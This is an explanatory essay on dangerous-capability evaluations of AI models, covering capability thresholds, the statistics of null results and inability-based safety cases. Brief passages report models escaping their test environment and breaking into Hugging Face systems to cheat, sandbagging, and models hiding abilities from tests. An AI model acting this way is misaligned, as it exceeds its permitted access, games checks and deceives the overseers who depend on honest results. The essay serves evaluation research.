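# Dangerous-capability evaluations as tests of absence and as measures of extent

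## What these tests are asked to show

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could contribute to severe harm. Common subjects are breaking into computer networks, helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and automating AI research. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and often during training, to decide how closely to guard it and whether to release it. The tests measure only ability, and separate alignment evaluations test whether a system is inclined to use an ability harmfully.

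Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) drew this division in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* and argued that developers need both. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a system's ability to escape its developer's control and keep copies of itself running. ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

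The same paper names three groups who can do the testing: the developer's own staff, outside researchers to whom the developer gives access, and independent auditors who judge whether a model is safe to release. The developer's staff know the model best and can examine parts of it that outsiders cannot. Outsiders work under tight limits, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Often they can only send the model questions and read its answers, and they get only days to test when they might want weeks. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

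Some evaluations are sets of exam questions, some are trials in which people attempt a task with or without the system's help, and some are practical exercises that the system carries out on a computer. The example used from here on is an invented practical exercise. Evaluators build a mock company network of several computers. They give a model a command line on one machine and tell it to fetch a file from a server it cannot reach directly, so it has to find a weakness, get into a second machine and continue from there. Each attempt starts from a fresh copy of the network and stops after a fixed amount of computation. A program then checks whether the model has submitted the file's contents. The model fails all 50 attempts. A result like this, in which the system never succeeds, is called a null result.

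### How a result becomes a decision

Developers tie test results to safeguards through capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer or government has said that a model needs stronger safeguards. The real concern is risk, but a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives as a practical reason for defining thresholds by capability. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to define tiers of risk in terms of capability, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a signatory has to claim that its model falls short of some level of capability.

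OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a fairly detailed procedure for making such a claim. It sets two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold if it removes existing obstacles to attacking at scale, either by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the Critical threshold if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and execute new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The framework requires safeguards before release for High capability and during development for Critical capability.

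Every model the framework covers first goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. If the scores stay under the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and recommend no further action. These rules come from version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025. Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising them.

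This procedure would treat fifty failures at the network exercise as a score of zero. That score would count towards a finding that the model needs no new safeguards, but it would not decide the matter alone, because the group considers all the available evidence, including how sound the test methods were.

### Three questions about fifty failures

Given the 50 failures, one can ask whether the capability is absent, whether it is below a threshold, or how much of it is present. People often conflate these questions, but each requires different evidence.

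The strongest claim is that the model lacks the capability. In the example, this means that the model could not get through the network with any prompt or tools, however many times it tried. The evaluators tried only one set of prompts and tools, 50 times.

The claim that the model is below a threshold is more modest in one respect, because it allows the model some ability. But it depends on how the exercise relates to the threshold. If the mock network is easier to attack than the "reasonably hardened" targets in OpenAI's High threshold, a model that truly cannot get through it probably cannot run whole operations against those targets either. If the mock network is harder, failing the exercise doesn't settle whether the model could run such operations. A model can also reach OpenAI's threshold by automating the discovery and use of practical flaws, which an exercise about moving through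 a network may hardly test, so a model could fail all 50 attempts and still reach High.

Measuring how much dangerous capability a model has requires a quantity, or at least a ranking. Shevlane and colleagues wanted to find out to what extent a model is capable of extreme harm. They called for tests with a wide range of difficulty, ideally with a numerical score, so that researchers could follow a model's progress towards a danger point. A zero on one exercise doesn't measure extent, because a model that can barely write a script would get the same zero as a model that got stuck on the last step.

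### Success rate, level and uplift

"How much" has three meanings in this field, and a model can be high on one while it is low on another.

The success rate is the share of attempts at a given task that succeed, which is 0 out of 50 in the example. The level is the hardest or most dangerous kind of task that the system can do, placed on an ordered scale. Suppose the same model also tries a much simpler exercise, a single website with a well-known flaw, and succeeds 49 times out of 50. Its success rate on that exercise is 98%, but its level is still low. A different model that finds a previously unknown flaw in a well-defended system once in 50 attempts has a high level, even though its success rate is 2%. An attacker who can retry many times may care little about the low rate. If attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance of success, 100 attempts give about an 87% chance of at least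 one success.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with the system than without it. The model that failed all 50 attempts might still greatly help a junior security tester. It could explain error messages, write small programs and suggest what to try next, and the tester might finish the network exercise in two days instead of the usual two weeks. Uplift would then be large even though the model's own success rate was zero. Conversely, a model that breaks into the simple website nearly every time gives no uplift to an attacker who already has free software that does the same job.

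Uplift therefore depends on the person as well as the model. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington research institute, makes this central to its account, explaining that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it weakens a constraint on a particular actor. Uplift also depends on which task the evaluators choose. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the other group would have.) In a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, the AI had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. This does not show that the effect was zero, but evaluators clearly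 cannot use a large gain in writing protocols as a measure of laboratory performance.

The thresholds mix these meanings. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology as uplift, meaning that the model gives a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Its Critical threshold for cybersecurity is mostly a level, since it depends on the kind of attack the model can carry out unaided. Most automated exercises produce a success rate, but neither threshold is stated as one, so somebody has to judge what rate on which exercise corresponds to the threshold. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, has a related problem with its separate scores for hazardous knowledge, resistance to adversarial questioning and the harmfulness of answers. The scores are in different units, so adding them up would be meaningless, and none of them determines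 the others.

### Errors and bounds

The terms for how far to trust a test come largely from medicine. Sensitivity is the probability that a test gives a positive result when the capability is present. Specificity is the probability that it gives a negative result when the capability is absent. Suppose the network exercise counts as positive if at least one of the 50 attempts succeeds, and the evaluators have 20 models that they know can break through such networks and 20 that they know cannot. If 14 of the able models succeed at least once, the sensitivity is 70%, and the other six are false negatives, because the test missed a capability they have. If 19 of the unable models test negative, the specificity is 95%, and the remaining one is a false positive.

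A test that came out negative for every model would have perfect specificity but no sensitivity, and its negative results would be worthless. Sensitivity is therefore the property that matters most when a developer relies on a null result. It is hard to measure for a capability that no model is yet known to have, because there are no known capable models to try the test on. OpenAI aims for evaluations with high "precision" and high "recall". Recall is the same as sensitivity, but precision is the share of positive results that are correct, which is not the same as specificity.

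A lower bound is the least capability that the evidence allows, and an upper bound is the most. Getting through the mock network sets a lower bound, because it shows that the model can do at least that. Fifty failures limit the plausible success rate on that exercise under those conditions, but they don't by themselves establish an upper bound on what the model can do at its best.

OpenAI's framework describes any one-time effort to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use. This is in some tension with the framework's thresholds, because the Safety Advisory Group needs an upper bound to find that a model is below one. OpenAI's answer is to test with the best tools available, allow for the remaining uncertainty and reassess as techniques improve. This is sensible, but the tests do not determine how much to allow for uncertainty, so that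 remains a matter of judgement.

OpenAI faced this problem with its model Astra. In August 2026, it announced that Astra's preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level, and it tightened controls before reaching a final view (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra's ability to hack was already accepted, but OpenAI lacked an upper bound on that ability that was safely below the threshold. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

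### Why a success and a failure differ as evidence

If one of the 50 attempts had succeeded, it would have shown that the model has the capability, since a model cannot complete a long chain of correct steps by accident. There are two exceptions. The scoring program may have made a mistake or counted something that falls short of a break-in; as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out, the scoring rule defines what a success is. Or the model may have cheated. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems of the AI company Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. A correct answer obtained this way does not show that the model can solve the exercise. The break-in itself did demonstrate hacking ability, and it was more alarming than what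 most exercises could show.

Failure has many more possible causes. The model may be unable to do the task. It may have refused because its developer trained it to turn down requests that look like attacks. The prompt may have been poor, the tools unsuitable or the computing power too limited. These last three are problems of elicitation, which means getting a system to show its best performance. The mock network may have contained a fault that made the exercise impossible. The model may succeed about once in 200 attempts and have been given only 50. It may even have failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators can exclude some of these causes, for instance by testing a version of the model that does not refuse, or by reading the model's written reasoning where they have access to it. They cannot exclude causes they have not thought of. CeSIA's *Limitations*, a textbook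 chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of GPT-4, which seemed unable to play Minecraft until researchers connected it to suitable supporting software. The chapter concludes that evaluations can confirm that a capability is present but cannot conclusively prove that it is absent.

A single success in the network exercise would show that the model can break into such a network, but not whether it was at the limit of its ability or could do the same to far better defended systems. A test may therefore detect a capability and still give little idea of how large it is. A larger capability is not guaranteed to be easier to detect either, because a more capable system may be better at recognising a test and hiding what it can do, and suitable tests may be scarcer for the most dangerous tasks. The test may then detect less as the capability grows, and 50 failures in a row could come from a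 model with almost no ability to hack or from a model with a great deal of it.

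## How many failures it takes to support a claim of absence

Assume for now that the mock network in the exercise was sound, that the model had good tools and performed as well as it could, and that every attempt had the same chance of success regardless of the others. The remaining doubt is whether the model failed by chance, because a model that occasionally gets through the network can still fail 50 times in a row.

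### The bound from an unbroken run of failures

Let p be the model's success rate on the exercise. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A model with a 2% success rate would fail all 50 attempts about 36% of the time, so 50 failures are weak evidence against a rate of 2%. A model with a 10% success rate would do so only about once in 200 evaluations. By convention, evaluators rule out every rate at which the result they saw had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The boundary is the rate that solves

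(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 failures the bound is 5.8%. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is almost exactly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, or 6% for 50 failures. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. The exact formula is the zero-success case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to bound a rate from a count of successes. Some evaluators instead report the upper end of a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and raises the bound for 50 failures to 7.1%.

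The 95% means that evaluators who use this method repeatedly will set the bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's rate is under 5.8%, since that probability would also depend on what the evaluators had reason to believe beforehand.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of at least one success in 100 new attempts, if the rate is at the bound |
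|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% (1 in 17) | 95% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% (1 in 100) | 74% | 63% |
| 520 | 0.57% (1 in 174) | 59% | 44% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% (1 in 701) | 12% | 13% |

It takes at least 299 failures in a row to bring the bound under 1%. No run in the table is long enough to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which would take 2,995 failures.

The last column matters most for an attacker who can retry. After n failures, the bound on the chance of at least one success in m further attempts is 1 − 0.05^(m/n). When m equals n, this is 95%, however large n is. After 50 failures, therefore, evaluators cannot rule out a 95% chance that the model would succeed at least once in another 50 attempts. To bring this bound below 5% for 100 attempts, they would need about 5,840 failures in a row, some 58 times as many attempts as the attacker would make.

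### Testing against a threshold

In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of absence as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluators choose a safety threshold p₀ for the success rate. They assume that the model's success rate is at or above p₀, and reject that assumption only if it would make so few successes improbable. With p₀ at 1% and a 5% limit on error, 50 failures are not enough, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 50 attempts 61% of the time.

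By the same arithmetic, one success in 473 attempts, or two in 628, still supports the claim that the success rate is below 1%. Either result would refute the claim that the capability is absent, so this kind of test can show only that the capability is rare under the test conditions.

Such a test also needs power, which is the chance that it clears a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. A test of 299 attempts that allows no successes would clear a model with a true rate of 0.1% about 74% of the time, but a model with a rate of 0.5% only about 22% of the time. Allowing some successes raises the power but requires more attempts.

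Bukkapatnam and Karuturi shorten the test further by making it sequential. After each attempt, the evaluators calculate how probable the results so far would be under a dangerous rate and under a safe one, and they stop once the ratio of the two probabilities is decisive in either direction. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. However, to conclude with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1%, evaluators need at least 299 attempts under any stopping rule, even if every attempt fails. In a shorter run, a model with a rate of exactly 1% would fail every attempt more than 5% of the time. The sequential test saves attempts compared with a longer fixed test that allows an occasional success.

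Stopping early is safe only if the method allows for it. Evaluators who repeatedly check an ordinary test with a 5% error rate, and stop when they like the answer, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers a procedure that controls this error however often the auditor looks, and that lets the auditor choose each case based on earlier ones. The procedure sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. This is possible when a fault is frequent enough to appear quickly, but 20 failures in 20 attempts at the network exercise would still leave an upper bound of 14% on the success rate.

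Developers usually test several capabilities, and each test adds a chance of error. If a model were exactly at the threshold for nine capabilities and evaluators tested each at the 5% level, they would wrongly declare at least one below the threshold up to 37% of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. Bonferroni's divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With nine capabilities and a 1% threshold, this raises the requirement from 299 failures to 517 on each. Simes's method is less demanding because it ranks the results and compares them with progressively looser limits. No correction is needed if the developer claims only that all nine rates are below the threshold, and does so only when every test passes. That claim can be false only if at least one capability at or above the threshold passed its own 5% test.

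The effect of a correction depends on which hypothesis the evaluators start from. In a study of uplift, researchers usually start by assuming that the AI gives no help, so a strict correction makes danger harder to detect. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends lenient corrections for such studies, reported alongside the uncorrected figures. When a study finds no significant effect, the paper recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits the researchers set beforehand. In the test for absence, evaluators start by assuming that the model is dangerous, so a strict correction makes it harder to declare the model safe.

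Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results lacked enough statistical power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. This finding depends on p₀, the success rate that a policy implies. Where a policy names no rate, as with OpenAI's thresholds, a developer who disliked the finding could dispute the choice of p₀.

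### How far a null result should change a belief

A bound does not settle how much safer a null result should make anyone feel. Bandana Kaur addresses this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. She compares two hypotheses about a model, an elevated rate of harmful outputs and an acceptable rate, which in most of her examples is half as high. The likelihood ratio of a null result is its probability under the elevated rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

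[(1 − p_elevated) / (1 − p_acceptable)]^n.

The odds of danger after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 means the test provided no evidence. Suppose the two candidate rates for the network exercise are 2% and 1%. Fifty failures give a ratio of 0.60, and someone who had thought the rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 38%. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 failures give a ratio of only 0.77.

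How small the ratio needs to be depends on the stakes. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should approve release only if the evidence brings the ratio down to 0.01. That takes 915 clean results if the elevated rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Any limit on the number of trials therefore means that a null result cannot shift belief by the required amount if the elevated rate is too low. Kaur puts the boundary at roughly −ln τ / [N(1 − r)], where τ is the required ratio, N is the largest feasible number of trials and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the elevated one. If 100,000 trials are feasible and the evaluators want only to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 in 100,000. She argues that below the boundary, enlarging the benchmark is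 futile and developers need other kinds of evidence, but she does not claim that any category of catastrophic misuse falls there. The boundary is much higher for practical exercises because each attempt is expensive. With only 50 attempts, a null result cannot halve the odds unless the elevated rate is at least about 2.7%.

Kaur also asks when a null result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure of the safeguards. For 520 prompts, the two are equally strong at an elevated rate of 0.13%, and above that the null result is stronger. At 1% it provides 3.8 bits of evidence against 2.8, where one bit is enough to double or halve the odds. This comparison is less reassuring than it first appears, because at 1% a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. One would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 at 1%, and two or three at the lower rate of 0.5%. The null result outweighs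 a failure that favours the elevated rate only when that rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

Besides running more trials, evaluators can strengthen the evidence by using a test whose results differ more between safe and unsafe models, a property Kaur calls discrimination. If a red-team campaign, in which experts probe a model at length, succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed set of prompts that produces harmful responses 0.1% of the time in unsafe models and 0.05% of the time in safe ones would need about 4,400 harmless responses to do the same. If the campaign instead succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failures together provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign, so a high success rate for attackers does not by itself make their failure informative.

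Two conditions apply. First, an expert who sends 100 prompts, each shaped by the last answer, must be counted as having run one trial. Second, evaluators must know how often their procedure succeeds against a model that has the capability, which means running it on one. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models and almost never report the result. If the network exercise has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%, as in the earlier example, the whole set of 50 failures counts as one negative result with a likelihood ratio of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. That result lowers the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to 24%.

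All these calculations concern rates under a given procedure. Kaur counts harmful outputs, which depend on whether a model refuses as well as on what it can do. She separately considers whether a model could produce the output under any elicitation. If a procedure has a 5% false-positive rate, a reproduced success makes the odds that the model has the ability 20 times higher. A null result barely changes those odds, however many trials it covers, because a model whose ability rarely emerges would produce almost the same results as a model without it.

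### Eight public test suites

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used suites, which have 250 to 2,100 items each. Seven have at least the 299 items needed to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful output on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts 73% of the time, and none on AdvBench's 520 prompts 59% of the time.

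The suites do worse at comparing models. Evaluators need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm rate from 1% to 0.5% between versions. The largest suite has a 59% chance of detecting that drop, and AdvBench has a 23% chance. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1% but no good evidence that it improved on the previous version.

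The audit uses only the suites' sizes and assumes the harm rates. Kaur points out that the suites don't all measure the same thing. The 250 prompts she counts for XSTest are safe prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. Her figures are best taken as an upper limit on what suites of this size could show if every item were a relevant and independent test.

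The relevance of the benchmark prompts is also doubtful. A clean result on one population of prompts places no limit on the rate in another unless something links the two. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers write.

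### Whether fifty attempts are fifty trials

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that attempts are independent and share one success rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates two levels of sampling that this assumption treats as one. Evaluators first draw a task from a population of tasks, then draw attempts at that task. Fifty attempts at one mock network are therefore a sample of 50 attempts but only one task.

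*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work with no hazardous content, provides data for checking how much this matters. Each model made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, the model Sol passed eight tasks every time, failed five every time and had mixed results on the other 12. Two randomly chosen attempts at the same task both passed 44% of the time. If all the tasks were equally hard and all 200 attempts independent, this would imply a success rate of about 66%. Sol would then be expected to pass about one task every time, and would almost certainly not fail any task every time. In the same setting, Opus passed six tasks every time and failed eight every time, which is just as hard to reconcile with a single success rate for all tasks.

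Attempts at different tasks are clearly not interchangeable. The mixed results show that repeating a task can change the outcome, but the counts are not enough to determine whether attempts at the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. An evaluator who had tested Sol on only one of the five tasks it never passed would have recorded only failures, even though Sol passed each of the other 20 at least once.

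The 5.8% bound from the network exercise therefore applies only to that network. In the extreme case, where a model either always or never gets through a given network, repeated attempts on the same network add no information. Fifty failures on one network then count as a single trial, and the bound on the share of networks the model can break into is 95%. One failure on each of 50 randomly chosen networks would lower that bound to 5.8%.

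Most real cases lie between these extremes. A common way to approximate the equivalent number of independent trials is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group of related ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. Ten attempts at each of five networks provide about as much information as 26 independent attempts if the correlation is 0.1, and about as much as nine if it is 0.5. Kaur cautions that the approximation is rough for rare events. But positive correlation always makes an unbroken run of failures more likely at a given average rate, so the simple formula overstates the evidence.

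She gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and one of the four prompts produced bad responses about half the time. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that produced a bad response, but not the share of all responses that were bad, which is closer to what users would encounter.

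### Splitting a task into stages

Testing the stages of a task separately can get more from a limited number of attempts. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues split a self-proliferation task into four stages and ran the model ten times on each, starting from a state prepared for that stage. Two early Gemini models failed all 40 runs. If these had been 40 attempts at the whole task, the upper bound on the success rate would have been 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. But a model has to pass all four stages to complete the task, so the stage probabilities multiply, and Phuong and colleagues could report a bound below one in 2,700 for a complete run.

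In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how many attempts the same record covers if the model's chance of ever completing the task must stay at or below 1%. Each try at a stage counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and the record covers 185 attempts. If the model keeps the stages it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, and the record covers ten attempts. An intruder who keeps access to each machine after getting into it, as in the network exercise, is closer to the second case.

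Both figures rest on untested assumptions. The prepared states must be at least as favourable as those the model would reach by itself, and there must be no other route to the goal. The chance of passing each stage must also stay under its tested value whatever happened earlier. A hidden common cause breaks this last condition. Suppose that in 10% of campaigns the model finds an approach that works at both stages of a two-stage task, and that it otherwise fails at both. Tests of each stage would show a 10% success rate, and multiplying the two rates would give 1% for the whole task, when the true rate is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite Højmark and colleagues, who found that stage-based estimates can understate how often models complete the whole task.

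### From a sample to every case

Most evaluations sample from a large family of possible tasks and prompts. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) find in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that whether a sample can support a claim about the whole family depends on the kind of claim.

Evaluators can test a claim about average performance by random sampling, without knowing how the model works. The number of tests needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many tests. A claim about several environments, such as different kinds of company network, needs more tests. In the worst case, evaluators have to sample each environment separately. If the environments overlap enough, one shared set of tests can cover them all, and its size grows only slowly with the number of environments.

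A claim that a rule holds in every case is different, because no feasible number of tests can in general establish how many exceptions there are. Wu and colleagues prove this for a broad class of simple programs by comparing a program that never makes an error with one that errs on a single block of consecutive inputs at a random position. Suppose a program has 40-bit inputs, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, and errs on a block of one million. An evaluator who tries 100,000 inputs has at most about a 9% chance of hitting the block. Otherwise the results are identical to those of the perfect program. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help, because every result is the same until the evaluator hits the block. The program that hides the errors can also be simple, since it needs only two comparisons to check whether an input lies in the block.

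The same proof applies when the hidden inputs are the ones that bring out a dangerous ability. Sampling can support the claim that a model succeeds on fewer than 1% of prompts drawn from a given set. It cannot establish that no prompt will make the model succeed, because the model could fail on every prompt that is feasible to test and still succeed on a block of untested ones.

The theorem is about the worst case, and it does not show that trained models hide abilities this way. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks but have not proved them. They also give a case where the structure of the functions being tested makes a small sample reliable. A parity function reports whether the number of 1s in certain positions of its input is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so five random tests would miss a wrong one only about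 3% of the time. To certify that a dangerous ability is absent in every case, evaluators would need a comparable reason to think that a model able to succeed anywhere would succeed often enough for a sample to catch it.

### Bounding a rate and measuring one

Ruling out a success rate often takes far fewer attempts than measuring one. If all of 299 attempts fail, evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. Estimating a rate near 50% to within plus or minus one percentage point at the same confidence level takes about 9,600 attempts, from the standard formula 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 0.01². It takes more because results vary most when success and failure are equally likely. With only 299 attempts, an estimate near 50% would have a margin of error of almost plus or minus six points.

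Measuring a small rate to within a percentage point takes relatively few attempts, but measuring it to within a small fraction of its own value takes many more. An estimate of 1%, give or take one point, is of little use to an evaluator because the true rate could be almost zero or as high as 2%. Narrowing that range to between 0.9% and 1.1% takes about 38,000 attempts. An evaluation large enough to show that an ability is rare can therefore be far too small to show how rare it is, or whether it has doubled since the previous model.

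## Whether failing a test shows inability

A bound on a success rate applies to a model with a particular set of prompts and tools and a particular compute limit. A developer needs further premises to conclude that the model cannot cause a particular harm, and together these make up an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) summarizes this as the claim that the risk is acceptable because the system could not do serious harm even if it tried.

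An inability argument is one way to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries use safety cases. An AI developer could also argue that safeguards would stop a capable model from causing harm, or that a capable model would reliably choose not to. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of these arguments. They observed that developers were already relying on it for their current models, often without saying so.

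### The steps of the argument

The template by Goemans and colleagues concerns hacking. Without its side branches, the argument runs as follows.

1. To cause the harm, an attacker would need certain abilities from the model.
2. A model with those abilities would pass certain tasks, if evaluators drew the abilities out well enough.
3. The model failed the tasks.
4. The evaluators drew out its abilities about as well as a real attacker could.
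5. Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.

Strictly, the conclusion holds only for attackers who are no better at using the model than the evaluators were.

In the template's main example, the harm is that a model lets a "technical non-expert" find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker. The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The model fails if it does not raise the non-expert's performance to the apprentice's level. It could solve some of the challenges and still fail the evaluation, so the argument does not depend on a null result.

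Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but they acknowledge that developers will have varying degrees of confidence. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the four premises and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%. The conclusion could still be true if a premise were false, but the argument would no longer support it.

### The abilities that the harm requires

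A developer using the template works out which abilities matter by describing specific ways harm could occur, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. There are too many combinations to test them all, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least those that require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model that cannot help with a basic attack is unlikely to be a serious concern for advanced ones.

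This reasoning depends on how well a human ranking of difficulty holds for a model. A model might be bad at a simple attack that requires tracking many small steps, yet good at spotting a flaw in source code that few people would notice. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) raise the broader objection that such reasoning assumes evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm. They think developers may be able to justify this assumption for misuse, because evaluators then need to find only the routes that human attackers would find. They doubt that anyone can justify it for a system acting on its own, which might notice routes that no human would.

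Goemans and colleagues deal with part of this problem by separating conventional attacks, which developers can list and test, from new kinds of attack. For new ones, the template relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case and a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. This is a reasonable way to respond to a capability, but it provides no evidence that the capability is absent. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could spread faster than a developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot effectively withdraw the model.

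Company policies also seem weak on searching for unfamiliar risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores measure only written commitments, so some companies may do more in practice.

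### Tasks as stand-ins for an attack

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one that is feasible to test and on which performance correlates with the ability of concern. Barnett and Thiergart set the stricter condition that any model that can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy.

Inferring inability from failure requires the stricter condition. Suppose ten models can break into real company networks and eight of them can also get through the mock network used as the example here. Performance on the two would be strongly related, but evaluators who relied on the mock network would wrongly clear the other two models. One of those might be poor at exploiting software flaws but good at writing emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords, which may let it break in without exploiting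 a flaw.

Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing tasks that every plausible route to the harm requires and making them easier than their real-world versions. Goemans and colleagues also propose comparing the model's scores with people's. Suppose non-experts with only an internet search solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts who also have the model solve 15%, the model has not raised them to apprentice level on these challenges. This comparison lets evaluators interpret the 15% score without knowing how it translates to a real attack.

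The calibration has limits. Goemans and colleagues note that study participants may lack the motivation of real attackers and face different constraints. When a model works alone, a score that predicts a person's practical skill may not predict the model's, because a person who can solve hard challenges has usually picked up many related skills and a model may not have. Commercial pressure could also lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, so the template suggests that outsiders check the selection.

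Narrowly failing every part of a dangerous task is weaker evidence of inability than it looks. A companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), points out that models can learn from material they encounter while working. A model that is slightly too weak at each component skill might reach the required standard during an attack if it found the right examples or instructions.

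### What counts as failing

A model that never succeeds has clearly failed, but most scores lie between zero and full marks, so the developer has to say what score would count as a pass, preferably before running the test. Company reports in 2025 often left this out. In several of them, companies concluded that a model lacked dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even though it had done well on the tests, and they did not explain what result would have changed that conclusion. Outsiders also had little information to judge whether the evaluators had drawn out the model's best performance.

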